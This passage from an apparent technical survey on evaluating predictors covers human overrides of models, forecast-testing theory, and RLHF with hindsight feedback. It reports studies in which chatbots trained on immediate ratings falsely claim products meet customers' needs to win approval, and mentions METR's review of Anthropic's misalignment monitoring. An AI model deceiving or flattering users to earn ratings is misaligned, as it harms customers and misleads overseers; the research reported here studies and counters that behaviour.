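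The volunteers may have used something in the photograph that the 33 features leave out, which is side information in the strict sense. They may also have combined the features in a way that such small trees can't reproduce. The covariance test does not distinguish these explanations. ExpertTest with identical records does, because no rule based on the features can separate two identical records. However, it requires enough identical records.

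### Giving and withholding the patient's history

Researchers don't have to infer side information from experts' predictions if they can control what the experts see. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 227 professional radiologists and X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist saw some X-rays alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI system's predictions, and some with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system was trained on X-rays and never received the history.

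Most of the radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients, first without the AI predictions and then with them. This let Agarwal and colleagues compare a radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without AI help.

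The history brought the radiologists' stated probabilities closer to the correct answers, reducing the average error of about 0.22 by 4.0%, or roughly 0.01. Because Agarwal and colleagues assigned the history at random, differences in skill between radiologists or in difficulty between patients can't explain the improvement.

The result is harder to interpret because the correct answers came from five specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history. If the history influences doctors in ways that have nothing to do with the disease, radiologists who see it will agree more with the specialists without becoming more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found similar results when they defined the correct answer in several other ways, but all of these also relied on radiologists' opinions. Most of these conditions have no definitive test to use instead.

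The AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, although the AI system was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the predictions reduced the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the system's by 18%, so they did not ignore it. On average, they did better when the system was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI system's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same image. Suppose a disease has a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by six. The correct probability is then 40%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice, once from the image and once from the AI prediction, multiplies the odds by 36 and arrives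 at 80%.

A human checker can make the same mistakes when deciding whether to override a model. An override depends on both what the checker knows and how well they combine it with the prediction, so a poor override record doesn't prove that the checker had no extra information. The radiologists' probabilities did contain extra information. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, the radiologists gave higher probabilities on average to patients whom the specialists considered ill.

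### Call workers and a faulty risk score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real cases in which workers overrode a risk model after a technical fault. In Allegheny County, in the United States, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from government records. The county later discovered that the model had received some incorrect inputs, often zeros, and had given some families the wrong score, an experiment that no researcher could ethically have arranged.

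De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most scores differed little or not at all. But among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated the cases with the highest true risk scores at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

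The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones, except at the top of the scale, where the system labelled some cases "mandatory" and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label, but 57% of those that had received it by mistake.

A recalculated score is still a model's output, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the workers were right. Later offers of services give some independent support. Among investigated cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. However, this outcome is available only for families whom the call workers chose to investigate.

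The workers could listen to the call and look up the government records, which still had the correct values. The study cannot separate these two sources. If the workers relied on the records, they used facts that the model was supposed to have but never received. Those facts still count as side information, because a representation consists of what reaches the model. A certificate that assumed correct inputs would not have protected against this fault, and a checker who saw only the model's inputs would probably have missed it.

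De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less inclined or less able to look beyond it. They could therefore use less side information than the experienced workers, even with the same access to it.

### Evidence that only the reviewers saw

Some judgements are too rare for any of these statistical methods. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates the risks of AI systems, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment was low. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

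Here, X is the public evidence and Z is the withheld examples. A reader with only X would not have the reviewers' reason to lower their opinion of the monitoring, however long they studied it. Without a recorded outcome to score either judgement against, the change of opinion is evidence that Z changed the reviewers' minds, but not that it made them more accurate.

Reviewers can at least tell readers whether hidden evidence mattered. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, did this after assessing AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the reviewers left out no redacted information important to their conclusions. This is an informal version of the null hypothesis that the hidden evidence makes no difference given the published evidence. Readers have neither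 Z nor a series of similar cases, so they can't test it with swaps or covariances and have to rely on METR's word.

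## What a record of outcomes can show about a forecaster

Readers of METR's report have no outcomes to compare with the reviewers' judgements. In other cases, a checker can wait for the outcomes. A doctor who thinks a prediction of 0.3 is too low can only argue the point on the day of the X-ray, but a few years later can count how many of the patients given that prediction turned out to have cancer.

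*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as asking a forecaster unresolved questions, waiting for the answers and scoring the predictions. Because this is slow, researchers usually ask a model about past events as if the date were earlier, and such questions can give away their answers. If someone from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, the question suggests that nobody had found any by 2035.

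Economists have found that a single record of outcomes, however long, often can't distinguish a forecaster who knows something from one who knows nothing.

### Passing without knowing anything

Suppose a forecaster announces each day the probability that tomorrow's outcome will be 1, which here means rain, and then sees what happens. A *forecast test* takes the list of forecasts and outcomes and answers pass or fail. Two conditions seem reasonable for such an exam:

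- The test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days.
- The test *passes the truth*. Whatever process generates the weather, a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

The second condition protects honest experts from a tester who knows nothing about the weather. But Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that for every such test, an ignorant forecaster can choose forecasts at random in a way that passes with about the same probability the condition guarantees an honest expert, whatever the weather does.

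*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives an example in the style of a calibration test, slightly simplified here. Each day, the forecaster states the probability of rain. The forecaster gets a penalty if it rains after a forecast below 1/2 or stays dry after a forecast of 1/2 or more, and gets a credit otherwise. After 10,000 days, the forecaster fails if penalties exceed credits by more than 1,000. An expert who knows the true probabilities and reports them honestly hardly ever fails, because the chance of a penalty on any day is at most 1/2.

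An ignorant forecaster can pass by announcing only 1/4 or 3/4 and keeping two tallies. H is how far penalties exceed credits on days with a forecast of 3/4, and L is the same figure for days with a forecast of 1/4. Either tally counts as zero if credits are ahead. The forecaster announces 1/4 with probability H/(H + L) and 3/4 otherwise. If H is zero, the forecaster announces 3/4.

Suppose H is 60 and L is 20, so the forecaster announces 1/4 with probability 3/4. If it rains, L rises by 1 with probability 3/4 and H falls by 1 with probability 1/4. On average, H² + L² then changes by

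2 · 20 · 3/4 − 2 · 60 · 1/4 + 1 = 1.

If it stays dry, H rises with probability 1/4 and L falls with probability 3/4, and the average change is again 1. The same cancellation happens for other values of H and L, so H² + L² grows by at most 1 a day on average, and its average at the end is at most 10,000. The forecaster fails only if H + L exceeds 1,000, which requires H² + L² to exceed 500,000, or fifty times that limit. A quantity that is never negative exceeds fifty times its average at most one time in fifty. The forecaster therefore passes with probability at least 98% in any weather.

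Sandroni's proof covers every test at once by treating the exam as a game against Nature.

1. Nature picks a process that generates the outcomes, and the forecaster picks a forecasting method. Both may choose at random. The forecaster wins by passing and Nature wins if the forecaster fails.
2. Suppose Nature has to reveal its process first. The forecaster can then announce the true probabilities, and passes with probability at least 1 − ε because the test passes the truth.
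3. By the minimax theorem, a player in such a game loses nothing by having to reveal a plan first, as long as the plan may involve random choices. (Sandroni uses a version by Ky Fan that allows infinitely many strategies.)
4. So the forecaster can also go first, which means choosing a method without knowing Nature's process. Some method still passes with probability about 1 − ε against every process, including one that produces a single fixed sequence.

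The argument proves that a method exists but doesn't construct it, and the forecaster has to know the test in advance.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, trace the paradox to Nature's inability to meaningfully randomise between processes when there is only one forecaster. Suppose Nature tosses a coin to choose between a month of rain and a month without any. For the purposes of the test, this is a single process with a 1/2 chance of rain on the first day. A forecaster who announces 1/2 that day and then predicts the previous day's weather gives the true probabilities for this process. The test therefore has to pass them, and cannot require them to know how the coin landed.

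The result matters to anyone hiring an expert, as Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) explain in *A Nonmanipulable Test*. Suppose the expert earns a reward worth 1 for forecasting and pays a penalty worth 10 for failing a test with an ε of 0.05. An informed expert accepts because they can expect at least 1 − 10 · 0.05 = 0.5. An ignorant expert, even a very pessimistic one, also accepts because the same calculation holds whatever the outcomes are. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, are more hopeful about payments that depend on how a theory performs. In their model, experts know the best current beliefs about the process rather than the truth, and such payments can separate them from non-experts if the experts can gather further information.

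### How much computation it takes to fool a test

The ignorant forecaster in Sandroni's theorem may need an impractical amount of computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) shows this with a test that itself runs fast. The test treats the outcomes as encoding a whole number m, followed by a list of primes. A forecaster fails only if the list is the correct factorisation of m and the forecaster, having seen m, gave that list a probability below ε.

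The test rarely fails honest forecasters, because each m has only one correct list of primes in descending order. If the true probability of that list is below ε, the list rarely appears, and if it is at least ε, an honest forecaster says so and can't fail. To pass on every sequence, including those that contain the factors, an ignorant forecaster has to give the right factors of every m a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor m by drawing lists from the forecaster's probabilities and multiplying out each one to check it. With an ε of 0.05, about one list in twenty would be right. Fortnow and Vohra also construct a test that forecasters can fool only by solving every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that probably contains much harder problems than factoring.

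Even plain calibration can be hard to achieve when the standard is demanding. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) proves that an efficient calibration method with a low enough error rate would also provide an efficient way to find approximate equilibria of games, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

*Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) seems to prove the opposite. It shows that if a polynomial-time algorithm generates the outcomes, an ignorant polynomial-time forecaster can pass every polynomial-time test that a forecaster reporting the true probabilities would pass.

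The two results are compatible because they differ in what Nature may keep secret. Fortnow and Vohra point out that Nature can easily draw two large primes, announce their product and then announce the primes. Nature starts with the primes, but a forecaster who sees only the product has to factor it. If the theorem of Chung and colleagues covered this case, it would yield an efficient way to factor such products. So if factoring is hard, their theorem must exclude a Nature that keeps such secrets.

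A simple argument, weaker than theirs, shows how the absence of secrets helps an ignorant forecaster. Suppose the weather follows one of 1,000 known programs, each of which calculates tomorrow's chance of rain from the weather so far. The forecaster starts with equal belief in all of them, updates by Bayes' rule and announces the average forecast. If the program had been picked at random, these forecasts would be the true probabilities, and the forecaster would fail with probability at most ε. That probability is an average over the 1,000 programs, so the chance of failing under any particular one is at most 1,000ε. If ε is one in a million, that chance is at most one in a thousand. The forecaster needs only about 1,000 times as much computation as one program. When the weather depends on secret primes, no known efficient program turns the public record into the right probabilities, so the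 forecaster has no useful forecasts to average.

Hu and Shmaya go further than Fortnow and Vohra by constructing a test that no computer program can fool, however long the program runs. The test can run in linear time. Every program fails it on some process that a computer could generate. A forecaster could fool the test only with help that no computer can give, such as being told whether any given program ever stops.

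### Asking about histories that never happened

None of these tests asks what the forecaster would have predicted if the weather had been different. Olszewski and Sandroni's test does. Before the first outcome, the expert has to hand over a complete theory, which gives a probability of rain after every possible history. A version that can reject a theory in finite time works like this:

1. The tester lists endless sequences of outcomes so that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. The sequences that are dry from some day onwards will do.
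2. For the i-th sequence, the tester looks at the probability, according to the theory, that the weather follows the sequence up to day t and leaves it at some later time. The tester finds the first t for which this is at most 1/2^(5+i).
3. The theory fails if the weather does this for any sequence on the list.

The probabilities in step 2 add up to at most 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, so a true theory fails at most about 3% of the time. If the theory is that every day is a fair coin toss, t is six days for the first sequence, seven for the second, and so on.

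Suppose an ignorant expert draws a theory at random, by whatever method. Every theory has some finite t for the first sequence, so there is a day by which the drawn theory has reached its t with a probability of at least 99%. If the weather follows the first sequence up to that day and then leaves it, the expert fails with a probability of at least 99%.

Step 2 depends on unrealised histories. To calculate the chance of leaving a sequence after day t, the tester needs to know what the theory would predict on every later day if the weather kept following the sequence. The daily forecasts don't contain this information because the actual weather has left the sequence. The test also gives up a fixed deadline, so a theory that has survived so far may still fail later. Both concessions are necessary, because Olszewski and Sandroni proved that ignorant experts can fool any test with a deadline,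 and Eran Shmaya proved in 2008 that they can fool any test that uses only the actual forecasts, even with an infinite record.

Few people could say what they would forecast after every imaginable history, but a checker can find out what a computer program would forecast after any of them. To do this, the checker needs what Dwork and colleagues call oracle access to the predictor.

Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that their test is likely to reject an ignorant expert, or that a theory that passes it is close to the truth. They also note a limit on every test that passes the true theory. Given any finite collection of processes named in advance, an ignorant expert can choose theories that almost certainly pass under all of them, much as the forecaster with 1,000 programs does.

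### What the tester already knows

Testers usually know something about how the outcomes arise, and this knowledge can restore the power of a test. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) calls the set of processes the tester considers possible a *paradigm* and requires experts to choose their forecasts from it.

Without such a restriction, an ignorant expert can pass the test in one of Pomatto's examples. An expert passes if the actual weather was more probable under the expert's theory than under a fixed benchmark. The ignorant expert picks one of the 2^n possible sequences of n days at random, declares it impossible and raises the probabilities of all the others slightly above the benchmark. With ten days, this strategy passes at least 1,023 times in 1,024. A paradigm can rule out such a ridiculous theory of the weather.

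Pomatto works out exactly when a paradigm helps. An observer can spread belief over the processes in the paradigm and predict by averaging them. A good test exists if, for some way of spreading the belief, the observer's predictions differ greatly from those of every process in the paradigm. (The difference between two processes is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event.) The tester can then pass experts who gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than this observer did. Pomatto also proves that, for a given number of days and a given risk of failing true experts, some test of this type is at least as hard to fool as any other.

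Suppose the outcomes are 1,000 tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and the observer starts by treating all biases as equally likely. An expert passes by giving the actual sequence of tosses a higher probability than the observer did. If the true chance of heads is 0.7 and 700 tosses come up heads, an expert who announced 0.7 gave the sequence about 28 times the observer's probability. Experts who know the bias pass about 99% of the time. Someone who announces a bias at random passes only if it is within about 0.04 of the observed frequency, which happens about 8% of the time.

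The test works because an expert must commit to one bias. If the paradigm also allows an expert to start at 1/2 and learn from the tosses, it includes the observer's own predictions, and the advantage disappears. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, show that ignorant experts can then fool every test with a fixed deadline. They construct a test that works, but it needs an infinite record.

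In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) propose a test in which the expert names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Stewart's test in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009) compares the expert's forecasts with the tester's own beliefs. By the tester's own estimate, this test very probably separates informed experts from ignorant ones. It rejects some informed experts, but only when the tester would soon have learned the true probabilities without the expert's help.

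### A second forecaster

The knowledge in a paradigm is the same for every case, like a doctor's general training. A checker may also have access to someone with side information about each case, and this changes what a record of outcomes can show.

The predictor for patients with random registration numbers gives all of them 1/2, and half have outcome 1, so its own record gives no reason to doubt it. Suppose the nurse who guesses correctly 80% of the time also writes down forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, giving 0.8 to patients the nurse expects to have outcome 1 and 0.2 to the others.

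Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened and picks the forecaster with the larger product. The nurse gives each guess a probability of 0.8, and the predictor gives it 0.5. Each correct guess therefore multiplies the ratio of the nurse's product to the predictor's by 1.6, and each wrong guess multiplies it by 0.4. After twenty patients and sixteen correct guesses, the nurse's product is 47 times the predictor's.

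The logarithm of this ratio grows by an average of 0.193 per patient, which is the amount of information, in nats, that the nurse's guess adds to the record. A nurse who was right only 51% of the time would add 0.0002 nats per patient and need about 19,000 patients to reach the same ratio.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that if one of two forecasters knows the true process, a fixed number of days is enough to identify that forecaster with any desired certainty, unless the other's forecasts are also close to the truth nearly all the time. Sandroni's argument no longer applies, because a coin toss between two processes doesn't reduce to one process when somebody knows how the coin landed. The nurse has this kind of knowledge about which patients have a chance of 0.8 and which have a chance of 0.2.

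*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes *cross-calibration*, a test that compares forecasts with outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40% in the same 500 months in which another puts it at 30%. The first expects about 200 increases and the second about 150. Chance typically moves such a count by about 11, so at least one of them will look badly wrong, even if each is perfectly calibrated when judged alone. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do. When such a forecaster is tested alongside an ignorant one, the ignorant one fails under all but a small set of processes. "Small" is meant in the topological sense, so the result doesn't give the probability of catching an ignorant forecaster.

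Comparing forecasters reveals less if none of them is informed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test still picks a winner when both forecasters are ignorant. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of their own test that at most one ignorant forecaster can pass, apart from a small set of outcome sequences, but it also fails some true experts. This version requires the forecasters to make their random choices independently. If they coordinate, they can behave as one forecaster, which leaves the checker with effectively a single record. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the forecasters are two copies of the same program using the same random numbers.

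### Guarantees that expire

Checkers also get faster computers and better methods over time, and Fortnow and Vohra's simplest result shows that a little extra computing power can be enough to run a test that a forecasting program may fail. For any such program, a checker can choose, for each day, an outcome to which the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. After ten days, the program has given the whole sequence a probability of at most one in 1,024. The test fails a forecaster only if exactly this sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it so low a probability. Honest forecasters almost never fail, but the program fails whenever the sequence occurs. The test has to run the program to find the sequence, so it needs more computing time than the program, by a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of days. A program that passes every test its makers can run this year may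 therefore fail one that somebody runs in ten years.

A certificate of outcome indistinguishability covers only tests up to a stated size. It stays true, but later checkers can run larger tests that it doesn't cover. If a predictor answers 1/2 for everyone and passes only because the outcomes are too hard to compute from the records, it will keep passing until a checker has enough computing power to compute them.

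The makers can leave a margin by certifying the predictor against tests larger than today's largest. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, a 1,000-fold margin would last about twenty years. At a tolerance of 0.1, the predictor might then have to be about 100,000 times as large as today's largest test, and a better algorithm could still eliminate the whole margin at once.

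In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a coded message that anyone could read by factoring a 129-digit number, and one of them estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 a team with about 600 volunteers factored the number and read the message. Attackers who record encrypted traffic today hope that quantum computers or new mathematics will let them read it later. The attack on 1024-bit keys that Google DeepMind's agents found in 2026, which needs less computation than earlier ones, also threatens messages recorded years ago, when those keys were common.

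*Everlasting security* is designed to survive such progress. It assumes that attackers are limited during a conversation but have unlimited computing power afterwards. Aumann, Ding and Rabin showed in 2002 how to achieve this against attackers with limited storage. A public source broadcasts random bits faster than anyone can store them. Two people who share a short key pick out the same few bits and use them to hide a message. An attacker who obtains the key years later still can't read the message, because nobody kept the bits that hid it.

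The guarantee for the predictor with random registration numbers also holds however much computing power grows, but it fails once side information becomes available. Cryptographers can design a system so that evidence disappears over time, but a hospital's checkers usually gain evidence as biopsy results, new scans and reports of deaths come in.

How long a computational guarantee must hold depends on how people use the predictions. A doctor who must decide today whether to operate can run only the tests that exist today. If the hospital keeps the records and the predictions, a court may examine them twenty years later with the computers of that time.

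## Judging answers after their consequences are known

A court that examines a hospital's predictions twenty years later can compare them with what happened, but people who rate a language model's answers usually do so immediately, before they have checked or acted on them. Developers use these ratings in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

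A rating given before an answer's consequences are known is partly a forecast. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people judge unfinished work by imagining where it is likely to lead. But raters base much of that forecast on the answer they are judging. Someone shopping for a television is pleased to read that the cheapest one has every feature they want, whether or not it does, so a false answer can earn a higher rating than a true one until they have used the television.

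### Chatbots trained with and without hindsight

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what changes when raters learn the consequences of an answer before rating it. Their chatbots advised customers in three invented settings: an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course catalogue. Each customer had a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot had a table with the price and eight features of each option, though some entries were unspecified. The customer saw at most the prices and had to ask the chatbot about the rest.

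The language model Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the rater. It talked to two chatbots and picked the one that gave better service. With *immediate feedback*, it judged from the conversations alone. With *hindsight feedback*, it also received a simulated outcome before judging, such as whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

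The purchases were scored separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

The table gives the shop results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO and with DPO. PPO uses a separately trained reward model to score new answers throughout training, while DPO trains directly on the stored comparisons.

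| Method | Feedback | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Average purchase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The harm was greater with PPO, perhaps because a model that keeps trying new answers has more chances to find ones that please the rater. With hindsight feedback, a third method, SimPO, scored 0.16, close to the other two.

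In one test conversation, the table gave no resolution for a $1,010 television. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback described it as 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model, the cheapest one the table listed as 8K.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, measured how common such false claims were about the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. When the table showed that the product lacked the required feature, Llama-3-8B claimed otherwise 12% of the time before training on immediate feedback and 68% afterwards. When the table left the feature unspecified, false assurances rose from 21% to about 85%. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions suggested that it had not become much more confused about the products, but its claims no longer tracked those probabilities.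 These results support the diagnosis, but they are not an independent replication of the remedy.

The main human study in *RLHS* involved 200 people recruited online and ten shopping scenarios. For each scenario, Liang and colleagues assigned ten people to a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten to one trained with hindsight. Participants asked questions, received replies written in advance, decided what to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

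| Chatbot's training | First rating | Second rating | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. But the participants spent no money, had a requirement the researchers gave them, and finished in about five minutes. The study measures the effect of learning a fact, and provides little evidence about how people judge advice after living with it for months.

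### How much of the future a rater needs to see

*RLHS* also contains a theorem about a rater who sees only part of what follows. Suppose consequences arrive in steps, and each step brings a reward between r_min and r_max. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ below 1 per step, so the total value of a history is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The rater compares two histories, a and b. The theorem assumes a *Boltzmann-rational* rater, who prefers a with probability σ(β(R(a) − R(b))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better history. If the rater sees only the first N steps of the consequences, the probability of preferring a lies between

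σ(β(R(a) − R(b) − m)) and σ(β(R(a) − R(b) + m)), where m = γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

The margin m is the most that the unseen steps could add to the difference between the histories. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the feedback approaches that of an ideal rater who sees everything.

If γ = 0.9, β = 1, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and history a is better by 1, an ideal rater prefers a 73% of the time. After ten steps, m is 3.1 and the theorem allows a preference rate anywhere from 11% to 98%. After fifty steps, m is 0.046 and the range narrows to between 72% and 74%.

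The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The rater must see what actually happened and judge it by their real preferences, with only random error. Rewards must also have fixed limits. If a disaster could bring a reward of −1,000, the margin after fifty steps would be about 46, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing. The feedback also does not necessarily improve with every step. A drug that helps for ten steps and harms for the next forty may look better after ten than it did at the start.

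### Simulated hindsight and real hindsight

In training, a language model simulated the customer's decision about buying a television and the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes are enough to remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead, provided that the simulator doesn't see the conversation, because flattering talk then can't improve the outcome. When they used the chatbot's own model as the simulator, it was less accurate, but the purchase score under PPO was still 0.12, compared with −0.71 for immediate feedback.

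This argument addresses flattery but not the simulator's own mistakes. If a simulator wrongly predicted that televisions with no stated resolution usually have 8K, training would reward the chatbot for recommending such televisions.

Simulated hindsight can also reveal less about the real outcome than delayed ground truth can. If a simulator has only the representation X, general knowledge and random numbers, its output carries no information about the real outcome Y beyond what X carries. An accurate simulator can show the rater how such cases usually turn out, but not how this one did. This limit mattered little in the shop, because the rater had less information than the chatbot and the chatbot's table already contained the relevant facts.

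Biopsy results can test a predicted chance of cancer only if they don't come from the predictor itself. If a predictor that gives a 0.3 chance of cancer also simulates the biopsies, 30% of them will show cancer, whatever the true rate. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) has the same problem. Its recommendation system earned the highest reward over ten rounds with simulated users, but the simulator assigned that reward, so the result measures how well the system suits the simulator. *ReLiveGym* (2026) avoids this by replaying real events and giving AI agents the outcomes that followed.

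A user's next message provides real hindsight after a very short delay, but most consequences of advice appear well after that message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on users' next messages, which often reveal that an answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that learning from the content of users' follow-ups helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

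In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots, then to rate them again when they opened an email on a similar subject. The extension recorded 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 pairs and fell in 20 of those.

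The sample is tiny, more than two thirds of the conversations concerned homework, and a related email doesn't prove that the advice had consequences. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, at p = 0.045. With five independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 21% of the time. The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently repeated a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, until one of them explained that the employer had repealed the policy.

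Time alone doesn't correct a rating if the rater never learns that the answer was wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Approval was above average for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. It was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted. This is partly because expressions of regret helped to identify these cases. But approval was again above average where users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users still held the beliefs, even when they had lost money or relationships by acting on them.

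### Outcomes that nobody sees

Outcomes are often visible for only some cases. If a bank rejects an applicant, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions, where the judge's ruling determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

The human study in *RLHS* had the same gap, because participants who bought nothing received no further information. Someone who bought nothing because a chatbot wrongly said that no television had 8K would never learn of the mistake, so they could not penalise it in their second rating. Raters with this kind of hindsight are more likely to discover that a chatbot falsely promised a feature than that it falsely denied one.

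The bias can be large. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical records. Half of them mention a steady job at interview, and 80% of these would repay, compared with 40% of the others, so the correct probability of repayment given the record is 0.6. But the loan officer lends only to those who mention a steady job, so the bank sees 500 loans and a repayment rate of 80%. On these loans, a predictor that predicts 0.8 passes every test, while one that correctly predicts 0.6 fails with an advantage of 0.2.

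In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the data give the probability of repayment (Y) given the applicant's record (X) *and acceptance*, but the bank wanted the probability given X alone. A certificate based on these data therefore covers only accepted applicants. The same side information that lets the officer outdo the predictor biases the data for checking it. If the officer had chosen at random among applicants with the same record, about 60% of the loans would have been repaid.

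Without further assumptions, the repayment rate for all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the rejected applicants would repay, to 90%, if all of them would. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when judges may see facts outside the record. It obtains exact answers only by assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same record, and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

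Sometimes an auditor can follow up the rejected cases, as the emergency-room study did by counting readmissions among patients sent home. When that is impossible, the auditor has three partial remedies.

With *randomised decisions*, the bank lends to a random tenth of the applicants whom the officer would reject. About 20 of these 50 repay. Counting each of them ten times gives an estimated 200 repayments among all the rejected applicants. Adding the 400 repayments among the accepted gives an overall repayment rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The bank makes about 30 bad loans to get this estimate, and in bail or medicine the same method may lead to an injury or a death.

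*Lenient and strict decision-makers.* Suppose applicants are assigned to officers at random. A strict officer accepts 50 in every 100, of whom 40 repay. A lenient one accepts the same kinds of people and 30 more, and 52 repay. The extra 30 therefore account for 12 repayments, a rate of 40%. The last 20 applicants' outcomes remain unknown, so the overall repayment rate could be anywhere from 52% to 72%, but the strict officer's decisions alone would leave a range of 40% to 90%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a related method called *contraction*, which Lakkaraju and colleagues applied to bail in 2017. It starts with the people a lenient judge released, removes those an algorithm ranks as most dangerous until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the two groups' outcomes, which are all known.

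If several experts consistently reject a kind of case, an analyst can record those cases' missing outcomes as bad. This fails when the experts share a mistake. In the loan example, the analyst would count all 500 rejected applicants as defaulters and put the overall repayment rate at 40%.

### Predictions that change what they predict

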